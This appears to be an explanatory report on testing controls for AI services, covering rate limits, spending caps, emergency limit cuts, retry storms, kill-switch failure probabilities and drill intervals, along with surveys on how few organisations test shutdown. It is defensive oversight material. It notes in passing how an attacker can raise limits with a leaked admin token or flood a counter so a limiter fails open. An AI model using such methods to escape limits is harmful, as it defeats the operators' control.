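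When a test request fails, the tester should check which limit caused it, because both providers also restrict how quickly traffic can grow. Anthropic's "ramp limit" is the customer's highest recent usage per minute plus an increment, and a sudden burst can exceed it even when the customer is far below the normal caps. OpenAI advises customers who have reached 1 million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, growing to 10 million a minute takes about an hour and a half.

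These growth limits matter to a company that plans to move all its traffic to a second provider if the first one stops. The sudden increase may trigger refusals even if the company's caps at the second provider are high enough. A drill that diverts 2% of traffic would not reveal this problem. Sending some traffic to the second provider all the time helps, because the growth then starts from a higher level.

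Models can also share a cap. Anthropic counts Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 together, so a customer who has used up the limit on one can't switch to the other. A customer can divide its account into workspaces with separate caps to protect one team's service from another's surge. In Anthropic's example, a company with a limit of 40,000 input tokens a minute caps one workspace at 30,000, which leaves at least 10,000 for the rest. If the company capped two workspaces at 30,000 each, a surge in one could still reduce the other to 10,000, because the overall cap still applies. The test with two customers would show this within a minute.

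Spending caps need a separate test. The invented looping agent would reach the $500 monthly cap of Anthropic's lowest paid tier in under two hours, but would take almost 28 days to reach the cap on the $200,000 tier. Customers can set a lower limit, but Anthropic warns that a limit on an account's default workspace might not count or stop some usage, including sessions of its hosted agents. Testers should set a limit of a few dollars and check that it stops each kind of work they run.

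### When someone else can raise the limit

In August 2023, rate limits failed at Sourcegraph, which makes code search software, even though the system counted requests correctly. The company's *Security update* (2023) says that an attacker used a leaked administrator's token to raise the limits of a small number of users. SecurityWeek adds that the attacker, or someone connected to them, had built an app that gave people direct access to the language model behind Sourcegraph's service. Users of the app created free accounts and asked the attacker for higher limits.

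Sourcegraph noticed the jump in usage and began to investigate. It deactivated the attacker's administrator account and temporarily lowered the rate limits for all free users, according to Vumetric's *Sourcegraph website breached using leaked admin access token* (2023). The lower limits also affected free users who had done nothing wrong, which may have been unavoidable while the company was still working out whose accounts were involved.

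Sending 101 requests to Sourcegraph from an ordinary account would not have revealed this weakness. Testers would need to try raising a limit with a junior employee's credentials, and then with an administrator's token from an unfamiliar machine. Both attempts should alert someone. The company could also require a colleague's approval for any increase above a set size.

### Cutting a limit in an emergency

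Suppose an operator lowers a customer's cap from 1,000 requests a minute to ten. If the service uses a token bucket and the command changes only the refill rate, the customer may still have 1,000 unused tokens and could send 1,000 + 10 × 10 = 1,100 requests in the next ten minutes. If the command also reduces the bucket's capacity to ten and removes the surplus tokens, the customer can send at most 10 + 10 × 10 = 110. Testers will miss the problem of leftover tokens if the test account has already emptied its bucket, so the account should be idle just before the cut and then send requests as fast as it can.

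Cutting a rate limit may also fail to stop work already in progress. A long answer continues unless the model servers check the limit again, and queued jobs can last much longer. Anthropic's batch processing has its own limits, and customers on the highest standard tier can have up to 500,000 requests waiting. On a service built like this, cutting the limit on ordinary requests might not affect the queue.

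To time a cut in the rate limit to ten requests a minute, testers can send steady traffic to every region from several accounts and note when each region last admits more than ten requests in a minute. If Europe takes five seconds to apply the new limit and Asia takes four minutes, the cut took four minutes. Testers should separately record when the service finished the last surplus answer or queued job.

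The test should also cover raising the cap again afterwards. Customers' programs may have queued thousands of requests during the cut, so the operator should raise the cap in steps.

### Load that keeps arriving

Many load tests understate an overload because their simulated users send a new request only after the previous one is answered. In a typical test, 100 users do this without pausing. If the service can answer 80 requests a second, each answer takes 100 ÷ 80 = 1.25 seconds, so the service appears only slightly slow.

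Real customers don't know that others are waiting, so they keep sending requests when the service falls behind. If 100 requests arrive every second and the service answers 80, the backlog grows by 20 a second. After five minutes, 6,000 requests are waiting, and a new one will take 75 seconds to reach the front. The delay keeps growing as long as requests arrive faster than the service answers them.

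Load generators should therefore send requests on a fixed schedule, whether or not earlier answers have come back. This matters particularly for testing limits. Suppose the company in this example limits the whole service to 90 requests a second. Simulated users who wait for each answer never send more than 80 a second, so their test never reaches the limit. When requests arrive at 100 a second, the limiter refuses ten and admits 90, but the backlog still grows by ten a second. The limiter works as configured, but the limit is too high because the service can handle only 80 requests a second.

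The prompts in a load test should have the same mix of lengths as real traffic. A service that answers 80 short questions a second may manage only two long summaries. If the company can't use customers' real prompts for privacy reasons, it can record their lengths and generate artificial text to match.

### What customers' programs do after a refusal

A refusal protects a service only if the program that receives it slows down. Many programs retry instead, and the retries multiply when several layers of software each retry. If a shop's website, its internal gateway and the model provider's software library each retry a failed request up to three times, each layer makes up to four attempts, and one click by a shopper can become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to the provider.

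OpenAI's official libraries automatically retry some refused requests, and the company tells developers to count those retries before adding their own. Refused requests also count towards its per-minute limits. If the shop's limit were 100 requests a minute and each failing click triggered 64 attempts, two such clicks could use up the whole allowance. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* warns that constantly resending a request can prolong the problem.

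The usual remedy is exponential backoff, doubling the wait after each failure, for example to one, two, four and eight seconds. But if a service refuses 1,000 programs at the same moment, they will all return together after one second, and again two seconds later. Each program should therefore add a random delay, called jitter. If the 1,000 programs choose random moments within an eight-second period, about 125 return each second. OpenAI recommends adding some randomness even when its refusal includes a wait time. It also recommends limiting both the number of attempts and the total time spent on them.

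A program also has to recognise refusals that waiting won't fix.

| Reason for the refusal | What the program receives | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cap on requests or tokens | Error 429, usually with a waiting time | Wait at least that long, then retry |
| Anthropic's ramp limit | Error 429 with its own code | Hold traffic steady, then increase it gradually |
| Anthropic's monthly spending cap | Error 429 without a waiting time | Stop and alert a person |
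| A spending limit the customer set at Anthropic | Usually error 400 | Stop and alert a person |
| Traffic to OpenAI growing too fast | Error 429 with the code "slow_down" | Send less, then increase gradually |
| An overloaded model at OpenAI | Error 503 | Wait, and wait longer after each failure |

A program that treats every error 429 alike could keep retrying against Anthropic's spending cap until the first day of the next month.

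Developers can test all this by replacing the provider with a small program that refuses every request, then clicking once on the website and counting the attempts that arrive. If they expected four and count 64, they should turn off retries in two of the layers. They can repeat the test with each kind of refusal in the table. One test should cut off an answer halfway through, because OpenAI advises against automatically repeating a request once the program has used part of the answer. If the request is repeated, an agent that has acted on the first half might place the same order twice.

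### Overloads that outlast their cause

Retries can keep a service overloaded after the original fault is gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) calls this a metastable failure, and *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang et al., 2022) collects examples from public incident reports.

In a simplified, invented example, a service can process 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. A network fault makes every request fail for one minute, and customers' programs retry each failed request up to three times, so the service now receives as many as 320 attempts a second. When the network recovers, most attempts still wait so long that the programs give up and try again. The retries continue because the service spends its time on requests that the programs have already abandoned. The same 80 new requests a second that the service handled easily before the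 fault are now enough to keep it down.

Recovering takes a much deeper cut in traffic than operators might expect. If every new request leads to four attempts, the service can keep up only when fewer than 25 new requests arrive each second, less than a third of the normal 80. An operator who throttles traffic to 80 will see no improvement and may wrongly conclude that the original fault is still there.

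An ordinary load test won't show whether a service can recover from a fault while traffic continues, because the test ends when the load ends. Testers should run normal traffic on a copy of the service, cause a short fault, remove it and keep the traffic going. If the service hasn't recovered after, say, ten minutes, they can lower the rate limit step by step until it does. On-call staff need to know the level at which it recovers, because that is the emergency setting.

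### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

The software that checks limits at Google Cloud caused an outage. Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reproduced in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), describes this software, Service Control, which checks that each request to Google's services is authorised and within the customer's quota.

On 29 May 2025 Google added new quota checks to Service Control, installing them one region at a time. This gradual rollout did not test the new code, which ran only when a certain kind of policy was present, and there was none at the time. The code also lacked proper error handling. At about 10:45 am Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields was inserted. Google's database copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again in every region.

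Google had built an emergency switch, called a red button, for these checks. Engineers were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. The switch was ready to go out after about 25 minutes and had reached every region within 40. That is quick for a company of Google's size, but the faulty policy had spread in seconds. Engineers spent about 30 of the 40 minutes preparing the switch and sending it out, and a drill could have measured that time beforehand.

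Those 40 minutes cover the switch but not the recovery. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* quotes Google's preliminary analysis, which put recovery at up to two hours for most regions. In the large region us-central1, the many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they all needed. They had no randomised exponential backoff, which AI providers now recommend to their customers. Google had to throttle the restarts and send some traffic to other databases, and full recovery in the region took up to about two hours and 40 minutes. Some products took longer, and Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) gives 7 hours and 27 minutes for the whole incident. Its list of affected products includes Agent Assist, an AI tool for call centres.

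The outage also took down the system Google uses to notify customers, so the first public notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that as well.

Google says that switching the new checks on gradually with a feature flag would have exposed the fault before it reached customers. That would probably have worked only if somebody had also tried a policy with blank fields, since valid policies might have caused no trouble. A test of a limiter should include damaged settings, such as an empty limit, a negative limit and a limit for a customer who doesn't exist. Testers can try these on a single test server, where a crash harms nobody.

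### Should a broken limiter let traffic through?

Google promised to divide Service Control into separate parts and make them fail open. Failing open is a good choice for ordinary quotas. If the quota checks had failed open on 12 June, some customers might have exceeded their allowance for 40 minutes, and almost nobody would have noticed. The separation is just as important, because Service Control also checks authorisation. Google would presumably not want that check to fail open, but it can't handle the two checks differently if they run in a single program that crashes as a whole.

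The decision is harder for an AI service that someone is abusing. Suppose an attacker has stolen a customer's access key with a limit of 100 requests a minute, and the limiter fails for 40 minutes. If it fails closed, it blocks the attacker but also every customer. If it fails open, customers notice nothing, but the attacker, who can send 5,000 requests a minute, makes 200,000 requests instead of 4,000. The company loses some money if the attacker only wants free answers, but an attacker using the model to look for weaknesses in hospitals' software gets 50 times as many attempts.

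An attacker may also be able to cause the failure deliberately. If the limiter fails open whenever its counter takes too long to respond, flooding the counter with requests from many accounts removes the limit. Testers should try this on a copy of the service.

When the shared counter is lost, each of ten servers can enforce a tenth of the limit by itself. This keeps the total at 100, but a customer whose requests all reach one server will be refused after ten. A company could also fail open for established customers and closed for new ones. Anthropic already makes a similar distinction by starting new organisations with limited history on lower limits, partly to prevent fraud. Failing open for established customers would leave a gap for stolen keys, however, since these often belong to such customers. Caps on spending and on an agent's dangerous actions should fail closed in most services,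 because a short interruption usually does less harm than a day of uncontrolled payments.

Whatever the company chooses, disconnecting the counter should trigger an alarm, and the drill should check that it does. Without an alarm, the company might not notice that a limiter has failed open until the next bill arrives.

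## How often must a stop be tested, and what does a clean record prove?

Engineers at chemical plants have worked out how often to test safety devices that often go unused for years, such as shutdown valves. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, rates a rarely used device by its average probability of failure on demand. According to *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010), this figure depends on the system's architecture, its failure rates, and how often and how well it is tested. Engineers can do the same calculation for a kill switch, although some of the calculation's assumptions fit software badly.

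### From test interval to failure probability

Suppose hidden faults in a shutdown switch arise at a steady rate λ, and that a test every T years finds them all and staff repair them at once. The probability that the switch is broken t years after a test is then 1 − e^(−λt). The average of this probability over the interval between tests is 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT).

When λT is small, the average is close to λT/2. The chance of a fault between two tests is then about λT, and the fault occurs halfway through on average, leaving the switch broken for half the interval. Lundteigen and Rausand derive both formulas in their university lecture slides, *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, and point out that the average is also the share of time the device is broken.

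The table applies this to an invented switch that develops one hidden fault every two years on average, so λ is 0.5 a year.

| Time between tests | Approximation λT/2 | Exact average | Days broken per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.25 | 0.21 | 78 |
| Three months | 0.06 | 0.06 | 22 |
| One month | 0.02 | 0.02 | 7.5 |
| One week | 0.005 | 0.005 | Under 2 |

This switch would fail in about one emergency in five if it were tested yearly, which is how often US rules require brokers to review their trading controls. Monthly tests would reduce the failure rate to one in 50.

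A company can also choose the failure probability it is willing to accept and calculate the test interval from that. Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* quotes IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the standard, which requires plants to set their test frequency by this kind of calculation. To bring the invented switch's failure probability down to 1%, the company would need T = 2 × 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.04 years, or a test about every 15 days.

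The switch is only one part of the stop path, however. Lundteigen and Rausand divide a safety function into a sensor, a logic unit and a final element such as a valve, and add their failure probabilities when these are small. An automatic stop of an AI service similarly has a monitor, a decision rule and a switch. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined 156 serious incidents on a Microsoft platform that runs language models. Automatic monitoring had detected about 74% of them. If an automatic stop relied on monitors that missed a quarter of emergencies, testing the switch every week would do very little to make the stop more reliable.

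### Faults that the tests miss

Few tests find every fault. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, notes that engineers cannot test some components while the plant is running, and cannot test others without destroying them or endangering workers. A French paper, *Les Probabilités Défaillance comme Indicateurs de Performance des Barrières Techniques de Sécurité* (2009), adds that a full test often stops production, for example when an emergency stop cuts the power, so plants prefer partial tests. They may close a shutdown valve by 15% or 20%, which shows that it isn't stuck without interrupting the flow. Stopping four of 40 servers is a similar partial test.

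If a test detects only a share c of the faults, the rest stay hidden until an emergency or until someone rebuilds or replaces the whole switch after a service life L. The average probability of failure is then about cλT/2 + (1−c)λL/2. *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, gives the same formula, with the time between complete overhauls in place of L.

With c = 0.7, monthly tests and a two-year service life, the invented switch has a failure probability of about 0.015 + 0.15, or 0.16. (The exact formula gives 0.15.) Nearly all of it comes from faults that the monthly test doesn't cover. Testing weekly instead of monthly would lower the total only to 0.15, but adding a complete test every six months to the monthly partial ones would lower it to about 0.05. IEC 61508's lowest safety level for rarely used devices requires an average failure probability below 0.1, so the monthly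 partial tests alone would not meet it.

To estimate c, Rausand and Lundteigen suggest listing the types of fault, estimating how common each is and how likely the test is to reveal it, multiplying these two numbers for each type, and adding up the results. Here is an invented estimate for a company that stops the same four of its 40 servers every month.

| Type of hidden fault | Share of all faults | Chance that the test reveals it | Contribution to c |
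|---|---|---|---|
| The on-call person has lost permission to use the switch | 40% | 100% | 0.40 |
| The switch crashes the program or does nothing | 25% | 100% | 0.25 |
| A few servers miss the command | 25% | 20% | 0.05 |
| Nobody has listed a copy of the model | 10% | 0% | 0 |

The total is 0.7. Choosing different servers each month would raise it at no extra cost.

Even a test that looks complete can miss many faults. Valve Magazine (2017) puts the coverage of a test that closes a valve fully at about 70%, and lower if the valve must also shut tightly. Merten (2025) writes in *Safety*, an article for the automation industry, that engineers often misunderstand or overlook coverage. A company that assumed its monthly tests were perfect would estimate the invented switch's failure probability at 0.02, about an eighth of the estimate with 70% coverage.

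### What do 12 clean drills prove?

A switch that fails each drill with probability p passes n drills in a row with probability (1−p)^n. If p is 22%, it still passes 12 in a row about 5% of the time, so 12 clean drills rule out only failure probabilities above 22% at the usual 95% confidence. Ruling out failure probabilities above 10% takes 29 clean drills, and ruling out those above 1% takes 299, which is about 25 years of monthly drills.

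A drill at the end of each month tests the switch when it has had the longest time to break. If faults arise steadily, the average chance that the switch is broken during the month is about half the chance at the drill. The upper limit on the chance of failure in an emergency at a random time is therefore closer to 12% than 22%, which is still a weak guarantee after a year of drills.

A mediocre switch can easily have a clean record. The invented switch, which breaks every two years on average, has a 61% chance of passing 12 monthly drills in a row. In an industrial example from Lundteigen and Rausand, a component with two hidden failures per million hours passes about 56 yearly tests before failing one.

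These limits also assume that the drills are independent and that the switch stays the same. Twelve drills run on the same server by the same engineer on quiet afternoons are closer to one drill than to 12 independent ones. No AI company will leave its software unchanged for 25 years, so a record long enough to establish the 1% limit would mostly cover systems that no longer exist.

A company with many services can collect evidence faster by pooling their test results. Twenty-five similar switches tested monthly produce 300 results a year. But if all 25 use the same flag software, a single fault in it could break them all, and 25 passes in one month provide little more evidence about that fault than one pass does.

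A drill that finds no fault is still useful, because it ends a period in which the switch could have been broken without anyone knowing. The company gets this benefit long before it has enough results to prove it.

### Weighing the cost of drills against the risk

At some point, extra drills cost more than they save. Suppose a drill costs C, a failed stop costs F, and a company has D real emergencies a year. If the company drills every T years and the stop breaks at a rate of λ per year, it spends C/T a year on drills and loses an average of DFλT/2 a year to failed stops. The total is lowest when these two amounts are equal, at T = √(2C/(λDF)).

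In an invented example, a drill costs $5,000, a failed stop costs $2 million, and hidden faults and emergencies each occur once every two years. The best interval between drills is then √0.02 = 0.14 years, or about 52 days.

| Time between drills | Yearly cost of drills | Average yearly loss from failed stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | $260,000 | $5,000 | $265,000 |
| One month | $60,000 | $21,000 | $81,000 |
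| 52 days | $35,000 | $35,000 | $70,000 |
| One year | $5,000 | $213,000 | $218,000 |

The result is not very sensitive to errors in λ, because of the square root. If faults are four times as common as the company believes, it will choose an interval twice as long as it should, but its total cost will be only about 25% above the minimum. F matters more because it is much harder to estimate. A company that counts only its own losses might put F at $2 million. Including harm to outsiders could raise it to $200 million, and the best interval would then be about five days.

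The example also assumes complete tests. With 70% coverage and a two-year service life, the untested faults would add about $150,000 a year however often the company ran its usual drill. If a complete drill cost $20,000, holding one every six months would cost $40,000 a year and save more than $110,000.

Drills can also cause faults. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Testing and Maintenance*, mention faults that staff introduce during a test, a repair or the restoration afterwards. If one drill in 100 leaves the switch broken until the next drill, the probability that the switch fails when needed can't fall below about 1%, however frequent the drills are. A quick check of the switch after every restoration is therefore worth including in the drill's budget.

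### Where a kill switch differs from a valve

The average probability of failure on demand is meant for devices that people need less than once a year. Stopping an entire AI service is probably that rare, but smaller interventions are not. The 156 incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied occurred within three months, about 12 a week, and about 96% affected a single endpoint (one address at which customers reach a model). *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which also used Microsoft's records, reports that engineers resolved 7.6% of serious incidents by adding or disabling features and dealt with some others by limiting one customer's request rate.

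If staff use a control every week, a real incident will usually reveal a fault before a monthly drill does. Such a control needs a check after each change more than it needs frequent drills. Staff don't routinely use the full shutdown, so the chance that it fails when needed depends almost entirely on testing.

Assuming a steady fault rate is a bigger problem. Software does not wear out the way a corroding valve does. It usually breaks because someone has changed it or something it depends on. Roth (2015), in *(Un)Reliability Budgets*, wrote that most outages of Google's services resulted from deploying a change. His colleague Hilton (2017) explained that Google's reliability engineers assumed every new release might contain at least one bug.

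More recent figures for AI services are consistent with this but weaker. Chen and colleagues attribute 24.5% of serious incidents to configuration and 21.5% to code bugs, though not all of these followed a recent change. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 outages at AI companies and the services around them. Among disruptions that affected developers and for which model providers gave a cause, 20% were attributed to a deployment or configuration change and 15% to a software bug. But 95% of the providers' status reports gave no cause, so these shares may not be representative.

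All these sources count service failures, so they leave out changes that broke only a kill switch, and there may be more of those than anyone has recorded.

Changes also undermine the assumption that emergencies arrive at random. Knight Capital's losses, for example, began on the first day of trading with its new code. A release can cause an emergency and break the switch at the same time, or it can start new servers that misbehave and that nobody has connected to the flag. The switch may then be much more likely to fail during an emergency than it is on average over the year.

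A second kill switch helps less if the same fault can break both. If two independent switches, tested monthly, are each broken 2% of the time, both are broken at once about 0.06% of the time. If a tenth of the faults break both switches together, the figure rises to about 0.26%, and if half do, it is about 1%. Lundteigen and Rausand analyze an industrial system that needs two of its three sensors to work. When a tenth of sensor failures have a shared cause, those shared failures account for about 87% of the system's failure probability. Two kill switches that share a login or a cloud provider could easily have more than a tenth of their faults in common.

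Nobody knows λ for AI kill switches. Wu's registry can't be used to estimate it because it records outages, not failed stops. A company can estimate its own rate from drills. If it drills 20 switches for a year and finds four faults, the rate is about 0.2 per switch per year. If it finds none, the rate could be as high as 0.15 at 95% confidence. Neither figure includes faults that the drills can't detect.

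### Which events should trigger a test?

Changes probably introduce most faults, so a company should test after changes as well as on fixed dates. A test after a change can be much smaller than a full drill if it covers what the change could have broken.

| Event | What to test |
|---|---|
| A new release or configuration of the gateway, the harness or the flag software | Whether the switch still stops one test server |
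| A new model version, server group, region or agent tool | Whether the stop command reaches it and the list of running copies includes it |
| A change of login system, permissions or credentials | Whether the on-call person can still operate the switch |
| A change in who is on call or who may decide | Whether an alarm reaches the new person, who knows what to do |
| A new fallback model or supplier | Whether users get usable answers from it |
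| An emergency repair or a return to older software | The switch itself, then whatever failed in the incident |
| A real use of the switch | Whether everything stopped, and whether the switch works again after the restart |

Emergency repairs are easy to forget once an incident is over. About 28% of the incidents in Ranganathan and colleagues' study needed an urgent software fix, or roughly one every two days on a single platform. Pope (2026), in *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution*, found that changes made after incidents in one large system were disproportionately concentrated in the server configuration and took more than twice as long to complete as other changes. A retest on the day after an incident may therefore come before the permanent repair.

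Some faults arise without any change by the company. Chen and colleagues, for example, list expired credentials among the operating errors behind 12.7% of serious incidents. Scheduled tests therefore still matter, especially for the full shutdown.

Combining the two kinds of test can greatly reduce the number of complete drills needed. Suppose there are 50 releases a year, each with a 1% chance of breaking the hypothetical switch, which gives one fault every two years on average. An automatic check an hour after every release finds 70% of these faults, and a complete drill every three months finds the rest. The average probability of failure is then about 2%, the same as with 12 complete drills a year alone.

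## How many organisations test these controls, and why do so many not?

Most organisations that use AI probably do not test their emergency shutdown regularly. ISACA (2026), an international association for IT audit, security, governance and privacy professionals, polled more than 3,400 people in those fields about AI in their workplaces. According to an ISACA commentary on the results, only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. Another 39% did not know whether a documented process existed.

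### What the respondents knew

The table shows the published answers to three of the poll's questions, including some that ISACA (2026) released in advance. The last column is 100% minus the total of those answers.

| Question | Published answers | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems? | 12% yes, and tested regularly; 39% don't know | 49% |
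| How quickly could you halt an AI system because of a security incident? | 32% within 60 minutes; 7% more than 60 minutes; 56% don't know | 5% |
| Who is ultimately responsible if an AI system causes harm? | 28% board or executives; 18% chief information or technology officer; 13% chief information security officer; 20% don't know | 21% |

The remaining 49% in the first row must include both organisations with no process and organisations that have one but don't regularly test it. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Adoption Outpaces Safety Policies, Leaving Organizations Exposed to Cyber Risk* reports that 20% have any process, a figure that ISACA's own press releases do not include. If that figure is right, 8% have a process that they don't regularly test, and up to 41% have none. The 20% may instead come from a separate survey answer, covering only organisations that have a process but don't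 regularly test it. In that case, up to 29% have no process.

Some respondents who answered "don't know" may work at organisations that do test, so the poll doesn't show that 88% of organisations don't. If every "don't know" concealed a tested process, the share that test would be 51% instead of 12%. If the organisations of people who didn't know resembled the rest, it would be about 20% (12 out of 61). The true figure is probably nearer the bottom of that range, because the kinds of people ISACA polled tend to hear about regular drills. Auditors ask to see the results, and security staff get paged.

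The figures for speed are estimates, and few of them can be based on regular drills. While 32% of respondents expected to halt an AI system within an hour, at most 12% had a documented process that their organisation regularly tested, so at least 20% of respondents expected to do this without such a process. Some may have stopped a system in a real incident or tried it informally. Others may have counted only the time from the command to the last server stopping, which can leave out most of the total time.

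ISACA also published separate results for 681 European professionals surveyed between 6 and 22 February. 59% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system, and 21% said they could do so within half an hour. Someone who doesn't know how long a stop takes may work for a company that can do it in five minutes, so these results don't justify ISACA's suggestion that at most organisations a faulty AI system could run unchecked for more than half an hour. The results also don't show that Europe is slower than the rest of the world, because the worldwide release used a limit of 60 minutes.

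### Who answered, and about what?

ISACA does not explain in its releases how it recruited respondents or how many people declined, so readers cannot assume that the sample was random. If it was, the margin of error would be about one percentage point for the 12%, which is based on 3,400 respondents. For the 59% in the European sample, it would be nearly four points, more than the gap between that figure and the worldwide 56%. Several respondents may also work for the same large company, which would then be counted several times.

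Organisations that employ audit and security staff may well take controls more seriously than average, in which case 12% is too high for businesses in general. ISACA also sells training and credentials in AI audit and security, and advertises them in the same press releases. This gives it an interest in presenting the numbers as alarming, though it is no reason to doubt the numbers themselves.

The wording matters more than the sample for interpreting the 12% figure. "Shutting down or overriding" could mean closing a service or having a clerk reverse one automated decision. "Tested regularly" could mean a live drill every month or a discussion once a year. The 12% might therefore include a company that only reads its procedure aloud once a year, but it would exclude one that stops its chatbot every week without a written procedure.

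ISACA's summaries also don't separate companies that run AI services from companies whose employees use them. Since 90% of respondents believed that employees in their organisation used AI, many were probably thinking of products such as ChatGPT, which their employer can block but can't shut down. The poll is therefore weak evidence about the few companies that host the largest models.

### Other surveys, and what nobody has counted

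Two other surveys give a similar impression. *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 71% of organisations had not run an incident response exercise for AI. Such an exercise can be much broader than a shutdown drill and may not involve stopping anything, so the share that have tried their kill switch could be much smaller than the remaining 29%.

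*72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) covers a study of banks by Wolters Kluwer, which sells them compliance software. The 72% figure combines two controls, and a bank could have a good kill switch without a procedure for reporting failures. The figure is not a reliable estimate of how many banks could stop a model, but it is worth following up.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) records information about 30 widely used agents in six categories, including autonomy and control. It can help buyers compare the controls that developers document, but it doesn't measure how many customers have tried them. Because the agents were chosen for their wide use, they are also not a representative sample of all agents.

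ISACA's published results include no figure for rate limits, so the poll can't show how many organisations test them or have practised lowering them in an emergency. The gap matters most for emergency reductions, because everyday traffic tests only the ordinary limits.

### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents?

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, asked what had stopped some of the AI systems that caused harm and what could have stopped the others.

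He started with 1,480 incidents between 2003 and 2026 from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He used 80 of them to develop his coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 independently. He then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213. Where the models disagreed, he applied rules he had fixed before resolving the full set and decided the hard cases himself.

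| What happened | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A private institution, such as the developer, stopped the system | 76 | 6% |
| A government agency or executive ordered a stop | 58 | 5% |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 | 3% |
| A platform or cloud provider cut the system off | 34 | 3% |
| A technical control inside the system stopped it in real time | 32 | 3% |
| No stop, although a usable means existed | 340 | 28% |
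| No stop, and the missing element was legal or institutional | 506 | 42% |
| No stop, and the missing element was technical | 126 | 10% |

No stop occurred in 972 incidents, or about 80%. Perez judged that a usable means of stopping existed in 340 of these but nobody used it. The other 632, or 52% of all incidents, had no usable stop. Press coverage has confused these figures. Financial Express, for example, wrote that roughly 80% of the incidents had no usable stop. The well-known "four out of five" refers to the 506 of those 632 cases in which Perez classified the missing element as legal or institutional.

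"No stop" also covers incidents that ended before anyone could react. In 2016, a security robot in a shopping mall hit a small child and continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez counts this as no stop because the harm was already done. A working kill switch would have changed the classification only if someone had pressed it in time.

The sample makes successful stops look rarer than they are. As Perez acknowledges, a database of harms will contain few cases in which an engineer switched a system off within two minutes of noticing a problem, because such cases seldom reach the news. He adds that the database includes some near misses, but they aren't labelled consistently enough to be counted.

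The coding is also uncertain. In 80% of incidents the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop would have been feasible in only 60%. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 meaning complete agreement. It was 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility, although kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they did here. Perez also rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, most of them chosen because they were difficult, and changed the coding of five.

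Perez did not record in his study whether anyone had ever tested the controls. His feasibility scale has separate categories for existing stops that were used and those that were not, but none for a switch that somebody pressed without effect. His figures therefore can't show how common that failure is, though it is the one drills are best at finding.

### Why organisations skip the tests

ISACA's releases do not include organisations' reasons for not testing. The explanations below fit the incidents and the poll, but most of the evidence for them is indirect.

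A drill takes money and staff time, and it is useful only if it uncovers a fault that would have mattered in a later emergency. In the earlier invented example, where a drill costs $5,000 and a failed stop costs $2 million, frequent drills are clearly worthwhile for the company but may look less attractive to the manager who has to approve them. A manager who holds only one drill a year and changes jobs after two years has about an 80% chance of seeing no failed stop in that time.

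The poll offers some support for this explanation. Only 22% of ISACA's respondents said that the return on AI had met or exceeded expectations, and an ISACA manager described "enormous pressure on organizations to show that AI is paying off". A planned interruption is hard to justify under that pressure. Concern about AI evidently isn't enough to make organisations test, since 45% of respondents called AI risks an immediate priority, nearly four times the share that reported regular testing.

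Divided responsibility is a second obstacle. An emergency shutdown can depend on the security team's monitoring, a manager's decision, an engineer's switch and a supplier's servers, and each group can test its own part without anyone testing the whole. When ISACA asked who would ultimately be responsible for harm by an AI system, no more than 28% of respondents gave the same answer, and 20% didn't know. Part of that spread reflects differences between companies, and the question was about blame after the event, which differs from authority to stop a system. But the 20% who didn't know would presumably also struggle to say who should organise a shutdown drill.

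Staff may also fear that a drill will cause an outage. The fear is reasonable, since Google's exercises have caused some and Cloudflare brought down part of its own network by using a kill switch. Engineers also have to explain an outage they cause during a drill, but not a decision to skip one. The published survey results don't show how often these concerns stop companies from testing.

The fear is stronger where the systems that depend on the AI have no fallback. Half of ISACA's respondents said they used AI to automate repetitive tasks, which people usually did before. A lender with 20 clerks who each read 50 loan applications a day might give the work to a model and keep two clerks. At first, the other 18 could come back for a drill. A year later they would have left, and stopping the model for a day would leave 900 of the day's 1,000 applications unread. The lender would then need the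 drill more than before, but running it would disrupt more work. Perez compares this with a chemical plant, where an abrupt shutdown can release the substance it was meant to contain, so operators have to stop the plant in a set order.

Suppliers also control part of the shutdown process. SC Media's *AI adoption outpaces governance, creating risks for businesses* (2026) describes how responsibility for AI risks is shifting, often without clear frameworks, to managed service providers, which run other companies' IT. A small business may assume that its provider tests the emergency shutdown, while the provider tests only what the contract mentions. This is a plausible reason for some missed tests, but SC Media does not report how often it happens.

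Customers can rehearse the withdrawal of a model by blocking their software's access to it for ten minutes, since they can't ask the provider to withdraw it for practice. A real withdrawal may come with little warning. According to Perez, the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the order that led the company to withdraw Fable 5.

### Code that runs only in an emergency

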